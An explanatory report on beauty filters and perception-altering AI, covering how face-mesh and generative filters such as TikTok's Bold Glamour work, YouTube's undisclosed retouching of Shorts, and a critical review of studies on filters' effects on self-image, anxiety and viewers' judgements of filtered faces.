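# How AI changes the way users see themselves and the world: beauty filters, manipulation and design norms

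## How software alters the faces and scenes people see

A beauty filter is software that changes a face or body in a photo or live video towards a standard of attractiveness. Most people come across one in a phone camera or in an app such as Snapchat, Instagram or TikTok, where one tap can smooth skin, enlarge eyes or narrow the jaw before the user takes the picture. *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?* (Zhang, Hao and Li, 2026), a study of Chinese users aged 18 to 44, describes how filters went from specialist photo-editing tools to a built-in part of everyday photography.

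Filters are one kind of perception-altering AI, which covers systems whose output changes how people see themselves, other people or events. Other examples are a photo editor that removes a stranger from a holiday picture and a chatbot that changes a user's self-image with words. Researchers know most about filters, and engineers have published enough about them for readers to follow how they work step by step.

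### From camera frame to altered face

A live filter repeats the same work on every frame of video, some 30 times a second, starting with finding the face. *Real-time Facial Surface Geometry from Monocular Video on Mobile GPUs* (Kartynnik, Ablavatski and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's method. A small neural network, the face detector, scans the whole frame and returns a box around each face, along with a few landmarks such as the eye centres and the tip of the nose. The software rotates the box until the eyes are level, crops the picture to it, shrinks the crop to 256 by 256 pixels and passes it to a second network.

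The second network estimates the horizontal position, vertical position and rough depth of 468 points on the face. Fixed links between the points form a mesh that moves with the user's face as they turn and talk. The network takes 2.5 milliseconds to run on an iPhone XS. Its average error is about 4% of the distance between the eyes, which is respectable given that trained people marking the same photographs by hand differed from one another by about 2.6%.

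From the second frame on, the software skips the detector and looks for the face where it last was. The mesh network also estimates the probability that the crop still contains a face, and the detector runs again if that probability drops too low. Because the network treats each frame separately, the points jitter slightly between frames. The software smooths their positions to keep them steady when the face is still, and applies less smoothing when the face moves fast so that the mask does not lag behind. *FaceCam* (2026), a paper on moving the camera viewpoint in portrait videos, still takes its face points from the same 468-point system.

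Once the mesh is in place, software can change the shape of a face by moving the mesh's points. In Lens Studio, the program people use to build Snapchat filters, the maker drags points on a face and sets the strength of the pull, according to Snap's *Face Stretch* guide. The software then shifts the surrounding pixels to match. If the maker pulls the jaw points inwards, everyone who later uses the filter gets a narrower jaw.

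Skin comes next. Snap's *Face Retouch* guide offers soft skin, whiter teeth, whiter eyes and sharper pupils, mostly with a slider for intensity. Softening skin is harder than it sounds, because a plain blur smears the eyelashes along with the pores. A common remedy, which *Facial Makeup Transfer Combining Illumination Transfer* (2019) uses, is the bilateral filter. It replaces the colour $I_p$ of each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of its neighbours $q$:

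$$I'_p=\frac{\sum_q w_d(p,q)\,w_c(p,q)\,I_q}{\sum_q w_d(p,q)\,w_c(p,q)}$$

The weight $w_d$ shrinks as the neighbour gets further away, and $w_c$ shrinks as its colour gets more different. The averaging therefore smooths away a faint blotch, which is close in colour to the skin around it, but keeps the edge of a lip sharp because the colours on either side differ more.

Finally, the software lays any make-up, glasses or whiskers over the mesh, combines the result with the rest of the picture and shows the finished frame, then repeats the process for the next frame.

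### Bold Glamour and filters that redraw the face

TikTok released the Bold Glamour filter in February 2023, and within weeks videos using it had more than 400 million views. Allyn (2023), in *Does the ‘Bold Glamour’ filter push unrealistic beauty standards?*, reported that it gave users thinner noses, more sculpted chins, raised cheeks and brighter eyes. People were startled that the filter stayed intact when they tugged at their cheeks and covered their eyes. The Taipei Times (2023) noted that waving a hand had been enough to expose earlier filters.

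A mesh filter places its effect wherever it estimates the face to be. When a hand blocks the face, the estimate goes wrong, so lipstick can land on the fingers or the whole effect can flicker off until the detector recovers. Luke Hurd, a consultant who has worked on filters for Instagram and Snapchat, gave much the same explanation in PetaPixel's *Hyper-Realistic AI Face Filter Shocks TikTok Users* (2023). In a video that Gizmodo quoted, he said that Bold Glamour "takes the camera image itself and then processes it."

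Hurd thought TikTok had used a generative adversarial network, which engineers train as a pair of networks. One produces images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and the first improves until its images pass as real. A trained network relies on numerical settings learned from many examples and doesn't search stored faces, so Allyn's description of the filter as comparing a face with a database of other faces is a little loose.

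All this is informed guesswork, because TikTok would not discuss the design. Another outside expert, the artist and researcher Memo Akten, interpreted the filter differently. In a post included in The Decoder's *TikTok's latest beauty filter is almost indistinguishable from reality*, he called its structural changes trivial once the software has built a 3D mesh of the face.

The two readings may be compatible, since YouTube's own generative effects use both techniques. *From massive models to mobile magic* (Vakunov and Svystun, 2025) describes how YouTube uses a large image model, too slow for a phone, to produce thousands of before-and-after pairs, then trains a much smaller network on those pairs to imitate it. On the phone, the software uses the mesh to find, straighten and crop the face, the small network redraws the crop, and the software pastes the new face back into the frame, all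 in under 33 milliseconds.

The training pictures include faces with synthetic hands in front of them. This is probably the best available explanation for why a hand in front of the face doesn't disrupt the filter. The network works from the pixels in the image, including those showing fingers, instead of laying a mask over a guessed position. Nobody outside TikTok can say whether the company trained Bold Glamour this way.

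A network that regenerates the picture can also change things no one asked it to change. Vakunov and Svystun say a careless design can alter details such as skin tone, glasses and clothing. YouTube added a separate step to preserve the user's likeness. It is also harder to know what a generative filter does. The maker of a mesh filter can list the points he moved, but outsiders had to measure the effects of Bold Glamour. In *Filters of Identity*, Doh, Canali and Oliver (2025) report that it lightened skin, made lips fuller, shrank noses and enlarged eyes. They also found that the filter applied different changes to faces it classed as male and as female, with no way for the user to correct it, and that it misclassified Black women especially often.

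### What an alteration is for, and whom it involves

An *idealising* alteration makes a person look better by some beauty standard. A *playful* one makes them look like a dog or gives them an enormous mouth. A *corrective* one compensates for the camera or the light, so the picture is closer to what someone in the room would have seen.

The technique alone does not show whether a filter is meant to beautify or amuse. Snap recommends its warping tools for funny faces, but its face mask can be used for realistic make-up as well as full masks, according to Snap's *Face Effects Overview*. Users also choose filters for different reasons. Pescott (2023) ran eight focus groups with British children aged 10 and 11, described in *How beauty filters like TikTok's 'bold glamor' affect tweens using social media*. The boys liked dog ears and long tongues because they made people laugh, while the girls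 used filters to look flawless.

The simplest filters adjust only the picture. *On the Effect of Selfie Beautification Filters on Face Detection and Recognition* (2021) examined the nine most popular Instagram selfie filters, which mostly changed contrast and lighting. But corrective changes are the ones that most easily become idealising, since a process that cleans up a grainy video can also make a person's skin look clearer.

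Each of these cases involves a *provider*, the company that runs the system; a *subject*, the person in the image; and a *viewer*, whoever looks at it. The subject and viewer are often the same person, at least at first. Allyn interviewed Annie Luong, a 28-year-old in Toronto who tried Bold Glamour after seeing other women use it. TikTok was the provider, and Luong was both the subject and the first viewer. She then posted the video, and some of the people who saw it told her she should always keep the filter on.

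Luong made a *chosen edit*, meaning she asked for the change and knew roughly what it would do. A *default alteration* is one the system applies unless the user acts to stop it. For example, in 2025 YouTube began using machine learning to retouch some Shorts, its short videos, after creators had uploaded them (Tubefilter, 2025). Skin could look smoother and ears sometimes warped, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). The musician Rick Beato thought he seemed to be wearing make-up. YouTube called it a test on a limited number of videos and denied using generative AI, according to RouteNote's *YouTube has been quietly editing creators’ videos with AI*. Music AI's *YouTube Reverses Course on Secret AI Video Edits After Creator Backlash* reports that YouTube promised an opt-out only after creators had complained.

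### From the retouching desk to the phone

Altered portraits are much older than phones. Magazine retouchers used brushes and airbrushes on prints, and later Photoshop, but the work took skill and the subjects were mostly models and celebrities. Ordinary people were first able to decorate their own portraits in Japan in the mid-1990s, in photo booths called *purikura*. MIT Technology Review's *Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves* traces the history from these booths to the first mobile phone with a front-facing camera, which Kyocera released in 1999, and then to selfies on MySpace and Facebook.

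Apps then let users retouch their own photos. According to *Cinch, filter, erase* (Coffey, Dobson and colleagues, 2025), Facetune promised professional-quality airbrushing and included a "make me pretty" button that adjusted the features automatically. Video retouching took longer to develop. *Video Face Editing Using Temporal-Spatial-Smooth Warping* (2014) described a method that beautified moving faces by warping them and borrowing skin detail from ten template faces wearing makeup. By 2015, Snapchat had bought the Ukrainian company Looksery and put live effects, which it called Lenses, on its users' phones.

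The platforms then gave the public tools for making filters. In their first year, Facebook's tools drew more than 400,000 creators, who released over 1.2 million effects. Snapchat and TikTok released similar tools. This makes it harder to say who provides a filter, since the company runs it but someone else may have decided how wide the eyes should be. Some of these creators had large audiences. *OpenFilter* (2022), a research tool for studying filters, included a beauty filter by an Instagram creator with 10.2 million followers.

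AI photo editors let users alter scenes as well as faces. In *Magic Editor Under the Hood*, the engineer Kelvin Ma (2025) describes how Google's Magic Eraser detects a distraction in a photograph, works out its outline, removes it and fills the gap with invented background. Such an edit may change what seems to have happened, not just how somebody looked.

### How many people use filters

There are few good counts of how many people use beauty filters. The broadest are company figures that MIT Technology Review collected in 2021. Facebook and Instagram reported that over 600 million people had used at least one of their augmented-reality effects (computer graphics laid over a live camera image). Snapchat reported that 200 million people played with or viewed its Lenses each day. These totals combine beauty filters with novelty effects such as puppy ears, and both companies were reluctant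 to separate them. Newer figures cover single filters. Doh and colleagues report 62.2 million posts for a TikTok filter named "Prettiest", with women making up almost 99% of its users, but one person can make many posts.

The most repeated figure, that 90% of young women filter or edit their photos, comes from research by Rosalind Gill, a professor at City, University of London. The university's announcement (Lines, 2021) described 2020 research with 175 young women and nonbinary people in the UK, 90% of whom reported "using a filter or editing their photos before posting". *Being watched and feeling judged on social media* (Gill, 2022) explains that participants in the wider project only had to be 18 to 30 and live in the UK. Those criteria suit a study built on long conversations, but they do not make the group a representative sample of British women, let alone of women elsewhere.

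The 90% figure also combines very different edits, from evening out skin tone to reshaping a nose, and doesn't show how often people make them. Study Finds' *Selfie-Image Problem* nevertheless said the participants edited "all of their photos". Narrower questions produce much lower figures. Blackett's *A Third Of Girls Won't Post Selfies Without Filters* reports that result from a UK survey of girls, some as young as 11. Among the young Australians Coffey and colleagues studied, all of whom edited their selfies, only about a third had ever dramatically changed the shape of their features. Most used filters or made light edits. So it's probable that some kind of editing is very common among young women in these countries and that heavy reshaping is much less common.

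Some of these alterations are welcome. Caroline Rocha, a make-up artist who told MIT Technology Review about a bereavement and a stroke, said that experimenting with filters had "opened a big window" for her. But a filter can hurt even someone who chose to use it. One girl in Pescott's groups drew herself happy with the filter and sad without it, though no one had tricked her into using it. A company can also secretly retouch a stranger's video without leaving anyone measurably worse off, yet this looks a lot like manipulation, meaning influence by some route other than giving people good reasons. The welcome, harmful and manipulative alterations only partly overlap, and the question is what puts an alteration into each group.

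## What seeing an altered face does to self-image and wellbeing

Experiments and surveys can show how often and how badly beauty filters hurt the people who choose to use them. Most of these studies measure how people feel about their looks a few minutes after seeing themselves altered. Nearly all start from one of three ideas about how filters could do harm. Filters could widen the gap between how people think they look and how they want to look, lead them to compare themselves with their own altered image, or lead them to judge themselves mainly by their looks, which is called self-objectification.

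### How a filter could affect its user

The actual–ideal gap comes from self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins published in 1987. People have a view of how they are and a view of how they would like to be, and Higgins argued that the distance between the two makes them unhappy. For looks, researchers can measure it by asking for two ratings and subtracting:

$$\text{gap}=\text{ideal attractiveness}-\text{actual attractiveness}$$

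A filter could widen the gap between how a user wants to look and how she thinks she looks, either by raising her ideal or by lowering her opinion of her own looks. It could also narrow the gap if she decides that she looks better than she thought or comes to care less about looking perfect. Kumar and Agarwal (2025), whose work Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026) summarise in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, heard about both kinds of change from 18 filter users in and around Delhi. Filters had given some of them a higher standard of attractiveness, and comparing themselves with other people had made them think less of their own faces. Others felt inspired and more confident.

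Higgins also described a gap between how people are and how they believe they *ought* to be. He linked this gap to anxiety and the actual–ideal gap to sadness, as Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*. Many filter researchers write about ideals but measure anxiety, so a link between filters and anxiety is not strong evidence that anyone's ideal has changed.

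Self-comparison extends Leon Festinger's 1954 theory that people judge themselves by comparing themselves with others. An altered selfie is harder to dismiss than a film star's face because it is recognisably the user's own face and looks attainable. If that is right, subtle filters should hurt more than crude ones. *Mirror, Mirror on My Phone* (Fribourg and colleagues, 2021) offers a little indirect support, as it found that people believed less in their own image when a filter deformed the face.

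Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts argued in 1997 that a culture which treats women's bodies as things to look at teaches women to look at themselves the same way, which they called self-objectification. In their account, the constant checking then produces shame and anxiety. A filter could encourage this by making a woman a viewer of her own face and showing her what to improve.

A plain mirror can have some of the same effects as a beauty filter, since people who see themselves tend to start comparing themselves with their standards. A good experiment on filters therefore needs a comparison group of people who see their own unfiltered faces.

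### A slimming filter on one's own face

Makenzie Schroeder, a doctoral student at the University of Missouri, became interested in self-comparison after watching a TikTok video of a woman who used a filter to shrink her body and called the result her ideal. Schroeder and her colleague Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz then ran the experiment reported in *Digitally curated beauty*, now the most cited on this subject. *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment's design.

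The participants were 187 American adults recruited online, 156 of them women, with an average age of 36. One group of 63 applied a face-slimming filter to their own image, 79 watched a video of another person using the same filter, and 45 gave their own image a blue tint. All three groups then answered questions about their looks, their weight and their attitudes to fat people.

People who had slimmed their own faces compared themselves with what they saw more than the other groups did. They also preferred the filtered picture to their real appearance, had a stronger desire to lose weight, reported a larger gap between their current and ideal body size, and ranked traits such as weight and attractiveness as more central to who they were. Somewhat surprisingly, slimming a face changed what people wanted for their bodies.

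The group also reported more "body dysmorphic thoughts", but the phrase sounds more clinical than the measure. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) gives one of the statements participants rated, "If I could look just the way I wish, I would be much happier", which plenty of people with no disorder would agree with.

Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz also tested whether self-comparison explained the results. In this kind of test, called a mediation analysis, researchers check whether the treatment changes an intermediate step and whether people who score higher on that step also score higher on the outcome. According to Soman and colleagues, comparison helped explain the effects on self-objectification, the desire to lose weight and anti-fat attitudes, but not the wider gap in body size or the preference for the filtered picture. Dysmorphic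 thoughts helped explain the effects on all five outcomes, but mainly when the researchers compared the slimming filter with the blue tint.

The experiment is decent evidence that people compare themselves with their own filtered image. It is weaker evidence for the claim in both news accounts that this hurts more than seeing someone else filtered. The mediation results also rest partly on correlation, because the researchers could randomise who used the filter but not how much each person compared themselves. Someone who already disliked her body may have compared herself more for that reason.

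The uneven group sizes (63, 79 and 45) are another worry. If everyone had an equal chance of being assigned to each group, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. The researchers excluded people who used the wrong filter, which probably explains some of the imbalance. But exclusions after random assignment can leave groups that differ in other ways, and Soman and colleagues found no report of whether the groups were similar at the start.

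### How large is an effect?

Reynolds reports that people who used the slimming filter had 11% stronger anti-fat attitudes. It is hard to know what to make of this number, because 11% could be a trivial difference on a scale where people's answers vary widely and a huge one where nearly everybody answers alike. Psychologists usually get around the problem by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how much people within a group vary:

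$$d=\frac{\text{average with filter}-\text{average without filter}}{s}$$

Suppose people rate their dissatisfaction with their looks from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation $s$ is 20. The group without a filter averages 50 and the group with one averages 56, so the effect size is $d=6/20=0.3$. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the filter group will be more dissatisfied than the middle person in the other group, compared with 50% if the filter had no effect. The two groups' scores would still overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen filter user would be more dissatisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group only 58% of the time.

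A small average shift can matter more at the extremes. If a clinic worries about the most dissatisfied 5% of people, and everyone's dissatisfaction score rises by 0.3 standard deviations, about 9% will now be above the original cutoff. This assumes that a filter affects everybody equally, which it probably doesn't.

The accounts by Dolan, Reynolds and Soman and colleagues give no value of $d$ for the slimming filter, but we can estimate what the experiment could have detected from its group sizes. Comparing 63 people with 45 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference only if $d$ is about 0.55 or more. If $d$ is 0.3, the chance falls to about one in three. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because only the larger, luckier results reach statistical significance. To detect an effect of 0.3 reliably, researchers would need about 175 people in each group,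 nearly as many as Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz had in total.

### Virtual make-up and self-esteem

Some people may feel better after seeing themselves altered. Javornik, Marder and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented self*, tested this with software that shops use to let customers try on cosmetics. To see whether the effect depended on appearance self-esteem, meaning how people generally feel about their looks, they measured it several days before the first experiment.

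In that experiment, 111 women, nearly all students, came without make-up to a laboratory at a British university. Some saw their faces on a tablet with virtual mascara, eyeshadow, foundation and lipstick. Others saw their unaltered faces on the same tablet, and a third group had no mirror and thought about their faces. All the women described how their faces looked that day, then rated their actual and ideal attractiveness.

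Women with high appearance self-esteem reported a larger gap between their ideal and actual attractiveness after seeing themselves in virtual make-up than after seeing their plain faces. Their ideals hadn't changed, but they rated their actual attractiveness lower. Among women with low self-esteem, the gap was about the same with or without make-up.

The statistical model behind this lets the effect of the make-up vary with self-esteem:

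$$\text{effect of virtual make-up}=b_1+b_2\times\text{self-esteem}$$

For actual attractiveness, $b_2$ was −0.67, so each extra point of self-esteem lowered the effect by about two-thirds of a point. The effect was clearly negative for women with self-esteem scores above 4.89, about 39% of those in the two mirror groups. It was clearly positive only for those who scored below 2.38, perhaps four women.

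The second experiment, with 76 women recruited from a Norwegian business school, had a different result. Women with low self-esteem had a smaller gap after they saw the make-up, because they reported less ambitious ideals, while women with high self-esteem showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the instructions mattered. In the first experiment they told women to study and describe their faces, and in the second they only asked them to look.

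Javornik and colleagues explain the role of self-esteem by saying that people unsure about their looks are more open to new versions of themselves, while confident people experience the altered face as a challenge. This may be right, but some of the pattern could also come from where the women started, because a confident woman with a small gap has less room for it to shrink than a woman with a large one.

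Virtual make-up had no significant average effect on the gap among the 76 women in the second experiment. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published result gives a $d$ of roughly 0.29, almost exactly the effect in the worked example. The sample was too small to distinguish an effect of this size from chance, so the result doesn't show that the effect was zero.

*How AR filters impact people's self-image* (2022), the team's article for business readers, simplifies these results. It reports that the gap was 44% larger for people with higher self-esteem and 16% smaller for people with lower self-esteem, as if this were one finding, but neither of the first two experiments found both. It also describes comparing people "before and after" they used the app, whereas these experiments compared women who saw the make-up with women who didn't.

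This research is also limited as evidence about filters because no group wore real make-up, so we can't tell whether the women reacted to seeing a digital alteration or to seeing themselves made up. Javornik and colleagues also warn that a smaller gap can be harmful, because people who come to see their ideal as reachable may spend too much time or money on reaching it, or even have surgery.

### Experiments that found no harm

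In the Leiden University master's thesis *The effects of real-time Augmented Reality Filters on self-esteem*, Theuvenet (2026) compared a filter that improved the face with one that made it look worse. Participants recorded a short video of themselves with one of the filters on, believing another participant would watch it. Self-esteem fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

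With only 11 participants, even if they had been split as evenly as possible, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was nearly two standard deviations or larger. Its null result is therefore very weak evidence that filters have no effect. Theuvenet's explanation, that seeing oneself on video and expecting an audience masked the filter's effect, is plausible but untested, since she had no group without a filter.

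Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry (2025), whose experiment Soman and colleagues include in their review, found a more encouraging result. Thirty-two students and recent graduates played games in groups of four, once over ordinary video and once as Memoji, Apple's cartoon avatars that copy the user's expressions. Self-esteem was much higher with the avatars ($d=1.05$). But the two sessions also used different software, FaceTime for the avatars and Zoom for the ordinary video. The avatars also hid the participants' faces, and the participants may simply have enjoyed an hour without looking at themselves.

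### What surveys of filter users show

Surveys include more people than these experiments and cover filters people actually use. Garg and colleagues (2026) surveyed 468 users of beauty filters in India and then 312 users of the app BeautyPlus. People who used filters more had a worse body image ($\beta=0.65$), more fear that others would judge their looks (0.39) and lower appearance self-esteem (0.25).

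A standardised coefficient, $\beta$, is a different measure from $d$. A value of 0.65 means that if one user's score for filter use is one standard deviation higher than another's, her predicted score for poor body image is 0.65 standard deviations higher. It doesn't show which came first. In the same surveys, people with a stronger wish to match their ideal selves used filters more. The researchers modelled that wish as leading to filter use, and filter use as leading to poor body image, but someone who already feels bad about her face has an obvious reason to use filters.

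The type of filter seems to matter. Caravelli and colleagues (2025) asked 340 undergraduates at San Diego State University about TikTok filters that improve appearance and about "goofy" ones. Students who used either type more often had more concerns about their bodies and faces. When the researchers put both types into one model, only use of the appearance-improving filters was still linked to these concerns. Many students presumably use both, which would explain why the goofy filters had looked harmful when considered alone.

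For a larger British survey, *What lies behind the filter?* (2022), Javornik and a partly different team asked 536 adults who had used an Instagram face filter in the past month about their motives. According to Soman and colleagues, those who used filters to present an ideal self accepted themselves less ($\beta=-0.27$). Those who used them to show themselves as they are, or to try on a transformed self, accepted themselves slightly more ($\beta$ about 0.15 for both) and were in a somewhat better mood.

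The common summary, "beautifying is bad, playing is good", slightly overstates this finding. Transforming oneself is close to play, but the survey measured silliness as a separate motive. It included no one who avoided filters, so it can't show that filters made idealising users worse off. We would also expect people who don't accept their looks to be more likely to idealise them. Still, two surveys in different countries, with different questions, both link the problems to idealising alterations rather than to filters in general.

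Surveys of women may also miss how filters affect boys and men. PsyPost's *muscle dysmorphia linked to use of social media photo filters* covers a Canadian survey of 912 people aged 16 to 30. Those who often used photo filters were less satisfied with their muscles, and the link was stronger among boys and young men. Their ideal is often a bigger body, which a study of slimming filters or lipstick would not detect.

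### Anxiety and filter use over six months

One way to find out whether filters or bad feelings come first is to question the same people twice. Ma and colleagues did this with 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35, six months apart. They estimated two equations together:

$$\text{anxiety}_2=a_1\,\text{anxiety}_1+b\,\text{filter use}_1+\dots$$
$$\text{filter use}_2=a_2\,\text{filter use}_1+c\,\text{anxiety}_1+\dots$$

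The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the first and second survey, and the dots for age, education and body mass index. Filter use predicted a later change in women's anxiety about their looks ($b$ = 0.45), and anxiety predicted a later change in filter use ($c$ = 0.28). If two women were equally anxious at the start but one scored a standard deviation higher on filter use, six months later she was, on average, 0.45 standard deviations more anxious than the other.

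This could mean that anxious women use filters and the filters make them more anxious. But a woman who worries about everything may also both use filters heavily and become more anxious over time, without either causing the other. Ma and colleagues did not measure general anxiety or neuroticism, and with only two surveys they could not separate changes within one woman from lasting differences between women. Both links stayed positive when they reran the model assuming that a quarter to just over half of the variation was permanent, but they had not measured the actual share.

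There are two reasons to be cautious about the larger coefficient. Women's filter use in the first survey correlated more strongly with their anxiety in the second (0.57) than their earlier anxiety did (0.47). This is odd, because earlier anxiety is usually the best predictor of later anxiety. The team also wrote its own scale for filter use, which asked about dependence on filters as well as how often women used them. Someone who says she can't post a picture without a filter is already revealing something about her anxiety.

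On average, the women in the study became slightly less anxious over the six months ($d=0.24$), even though their filter use hardly changed. This doesn't rule out the circle, since other things may have improved in the meantime, but filters clearly weren't making everyone steadily more anxious.

Ma and colleagues also found no reliable sign that media literacy, such as knowing that most appearance images online have been digitally altered, weakened the path from anxiety about looks, through fear of other people's judgement, to filter use. In one exploratory test, fear of judgement predicted filter use more strongly among the more media-literate women. The researchers had not planned that test and did not correct for running several, so the result could easily be due to chance. But it fits the experiments in which people reacted to alterations they had watched appear on their own faces.

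### Eight studies

Soman and colleagues tried in 2026 to collect all the research on how altered images of the self affect self-image. They searched two databases for work published since 2021, found 624 records, and kept eight studies after removing duplicates and checking the rest. Seven of the eight appear above: the slimming-filter, make-up and avatar experiments, the interviews around Delhi, and the Indian, San Diego and British surveys.

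Soman and colleagues read too much into the eighth study, which they present as a sign that realistic images of the self are harmless. In that study, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people lifelike 3D figures, some built from scans of their own bodies, and asked them to estimate the figures' weight. People identified more with figures that resembled them and judged those figures' weight more accurately. Fiedler and colleagues measured self-esteem and worries about body shape only as traits that might affect the weight estimates, and did not test whether the figures made anyone feel better or worse.

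The review undercounts the randomised experiments. It counts only the one with the slimming filter, but Javornik and colleagues also randomly assigned women in their make-up experiments, which the review's own quality table classes as randomised trials. The review also reports that virtual make-up widened the actual–ideal gap, then adds that the direction depended on self-esteem. In the original paper, the gap widened only among women with high self-esteem in the first experiment and narrowed only among women with low self-esteem in the second.

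Eight is probably an undercount too. The search required terms such as "self-discrepancy", "ideal self" or "self-comparison", so it would have missed an experiment on filters and mood whose summary used none of them. The rules also excluded theses. Null results like Theuvenet's are less likely to reach a journal than striking ones, so a review of journals alone can make an effect look more consistent than it is.

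The evidence would be thin even with a few more studies. Each experiment lasted a single session, so none can show whether a bad feeling after five minutes with a filter fades within hours or builds up over years of daily use. The obvious way to find out would be to randomly assign several hundred regular users either to give up idealising filters for a month or two or to carry on as usual. None of the eight studies did anything like this.

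None of these studies focused on adolescents either, though much of the public worry is about teenage girls. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's participants were 36 on average, and many had grown up before these filters existed. Younger people might be more vulnerable because their self-image is less settled, or less vulnerable because they know how images are altered, and research on adults can't show which is true.

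Soman and colleagues also do not mention preregistration, which means publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data. It would help because researchers in this field measure many things at once. The slimming-filter experiment had five main outcomes and two possible intermediate steps, and the make-up experiments tested for effects at different levels of self-esteem. The more combinations researchers test, the more likely some are to look significant by chance.

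In all eight studies, people knew that the image was altered. Nobody has measured what happens to a user's self-image when a phone or platform smooths her face by default without telling her. She might not compare her real face with the altered one, because she takes the picture as real, or she might be more shaken when she next looks in a mirror. The existing results show that an open, chosen alteration can make some people feel worse, but they provide very little evidence about hidden alterations.

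### Body dysmorphic disorder and cosmetic surgery

The most alarming claim about filters is that they make people ill. In 2018 Tijion Esho, a British cosmetic doctor, coined the term "Snapchat dysmorphia" for patients who asked for procedures to make them look like their filtered selves, according to Theuvenet. The term describes something doctors had noticed, but it is not a diagnosis. Body dysmorphic disorder, by contrast, is a psychiatric condition in which preoccupation with flaws that others can barely see causes serious distress or disrupts people's lives.

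None of the filter studies shows that filters cause body dysmorphic disorder. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz recorded how far people agreed with a set of statements just after using a filter. Caravelli and colleagues found that 18% of their students scored above a questionnaire's cut-off for a probable body dysmorphic or eating disorder. Such a questionnaire identifies people who may need a proper assessment, but it can't diagnose them. All the students had used TikTok in the previous two weeks, so there was no group of non-users to show whether 18% was unusually high. To test whether filters cause the disorder, researchers would have to follow people who don't have it, record their filter use and see who is later diagnosed by a clinician.

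There is more material on surgery, though most of it comes from surgeons. Theuvenet cites surveys by the American Academy of Facial Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery, in which 55% of surgeons in 2017 and 72% in 2019 reported seeing patients who wanted to look better in selfies. These are percentages of surgeons, so a surgeon with one such patient counts as much as one with fifty. Wanting to look better in selfies is also different from wanting to look like a filtered image. The figures suggest that more surgeons were hearing about selfies, but they don't measure how many operations happened because of filters.

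Patients' own answers have similar limits. *The association between use of social media and the development of body dysmorphic disorder* cites a Saudi study in which 38% of young people said they would like cosmetic surgery to look better in selfies, but many of them will never seek it. *Influence of Social Media Filters on Plastic Surgery*, written from the surgeon's perspective, describes patients whose expectations come from altered images. This is good evidence that filters affect what patients ask surgeons for, but much weaker evidence that filters lead people to consult a surgeon.

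The idea is plausible because some filters imitate the results of cosmetic surgery. In *Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter*, Petrova (2025) reports that Toms and colleagues measured how the filter changed ten women's faces. On average, it made the upper lip 25% taller and the lower lip 16% taller, and it removed wrinkles and dark patches. Many of the structural changes were under 10%. A surgeon could reproduce some of these changes. But the study measured only the pictures, so it can't show whether the women felt worse or wanted surgery.

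Even a strong correlation between filter use and cosmetic surgery would not show that filters lead people to seek surgery. People who already dislike their faces have a reason to do both, so the two would be correlated even if filters had no effect.

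## How altered images change judgements of other people and memories of events

Most people who see a filtered selfie are looking at someone else's face, and many have never seen that face without the filter. Experiments on these viewers are larger than most experiments on self-image, partly because they are easier to run. Researchers can filter a photograph, show the original and filtered versions to different strangers, and compare their answers.

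### The halo effect

People tend to assume that good-looking people have other virtues, such as intelligence and honesty, although attractiveness is not correlated with measured intelligence. The classic paper on this "attractiveness halo effect" is *What Is Beautiful Is Good* (1972) by Dion, Berscheid and Walster. Later studies linked good looks to better job prospects, higher salaries and lighter criminal sentences. Many of these studies compared attractive people with less attractive ones, whereas a filter lets researchers compare a person with a more attractive version of the same person.

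In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a selfie app with over 500 million downloads to filter 462 photographs of men and women with neutral expressions. They asked 2,748 adults, mostly white and living in Britain or the United States, to rate ten faces each on seven-point scales. The researchers did not tell participants that half of the faces were filtered, and nobody saw the same person twice. Each picture's score was the median of at least 25 ratings.

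The median gain in attractiveness was one point. Scores rose for 444 of the 462 faces and stayed the same for the other 18. About 17% of faces scored 5 or more before the filter, and about 75% did afterwards. Women gained slightly more than men, and middle-aged people more than the young.

Faces that first scored low gained the most. Some of this would happen with any filter, because a face that starts at 6 can gain only one point, and a face that first scored low by chance will usually score higher with new raters. But the variance of the scores also fell from 0.83 to 0.60, which chance alone would not cause, so the filter probably did help plainer faces more.

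The filtered faces also scored higher for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. To see how closely each trait followed looks, Gulati and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores, once for the original faces and once for the filtered ones:

$$\text{trait score}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{attractiveness score}$$

$\beta_1$ is the increase in a trait rating for each extra point of attractiveness. A line fitted this way passes through the average attractiveness and the average trait rating, so we can use it to calculate how much each trait's average rating rose. For intelligence, the original faces average $3.18+0.30\times3.57\approx4.25$ and the filtered ones $4.11+0.12\times5.01\approx4.71$, a gain of nearly half a point.

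| Trait | $\beta_1$, original faces | $\beta_1$, filtered faces | Approximate average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.8 |

The filter raised average attractiveness ratings by 1.44 points. Among the original faces, those rated that much more attractive also tended to be rated about 0.4 points more intelligent and 0.3 points more trustworthy. So raters judged people with filtered faces to be at least as intelligent and trustworthy as people who were equally attractive without the filter.

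The link between looks and perceived intelligence was much weaker among the filtered faces, apparently because extra beauty adds less to perceived intelligence when a face is already attractive. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could reduce the halo effect. This might work if everybody used one. If only some people do, as now, the halo effect gives them an advantage of half a point in perceived intelligence over those who don't.

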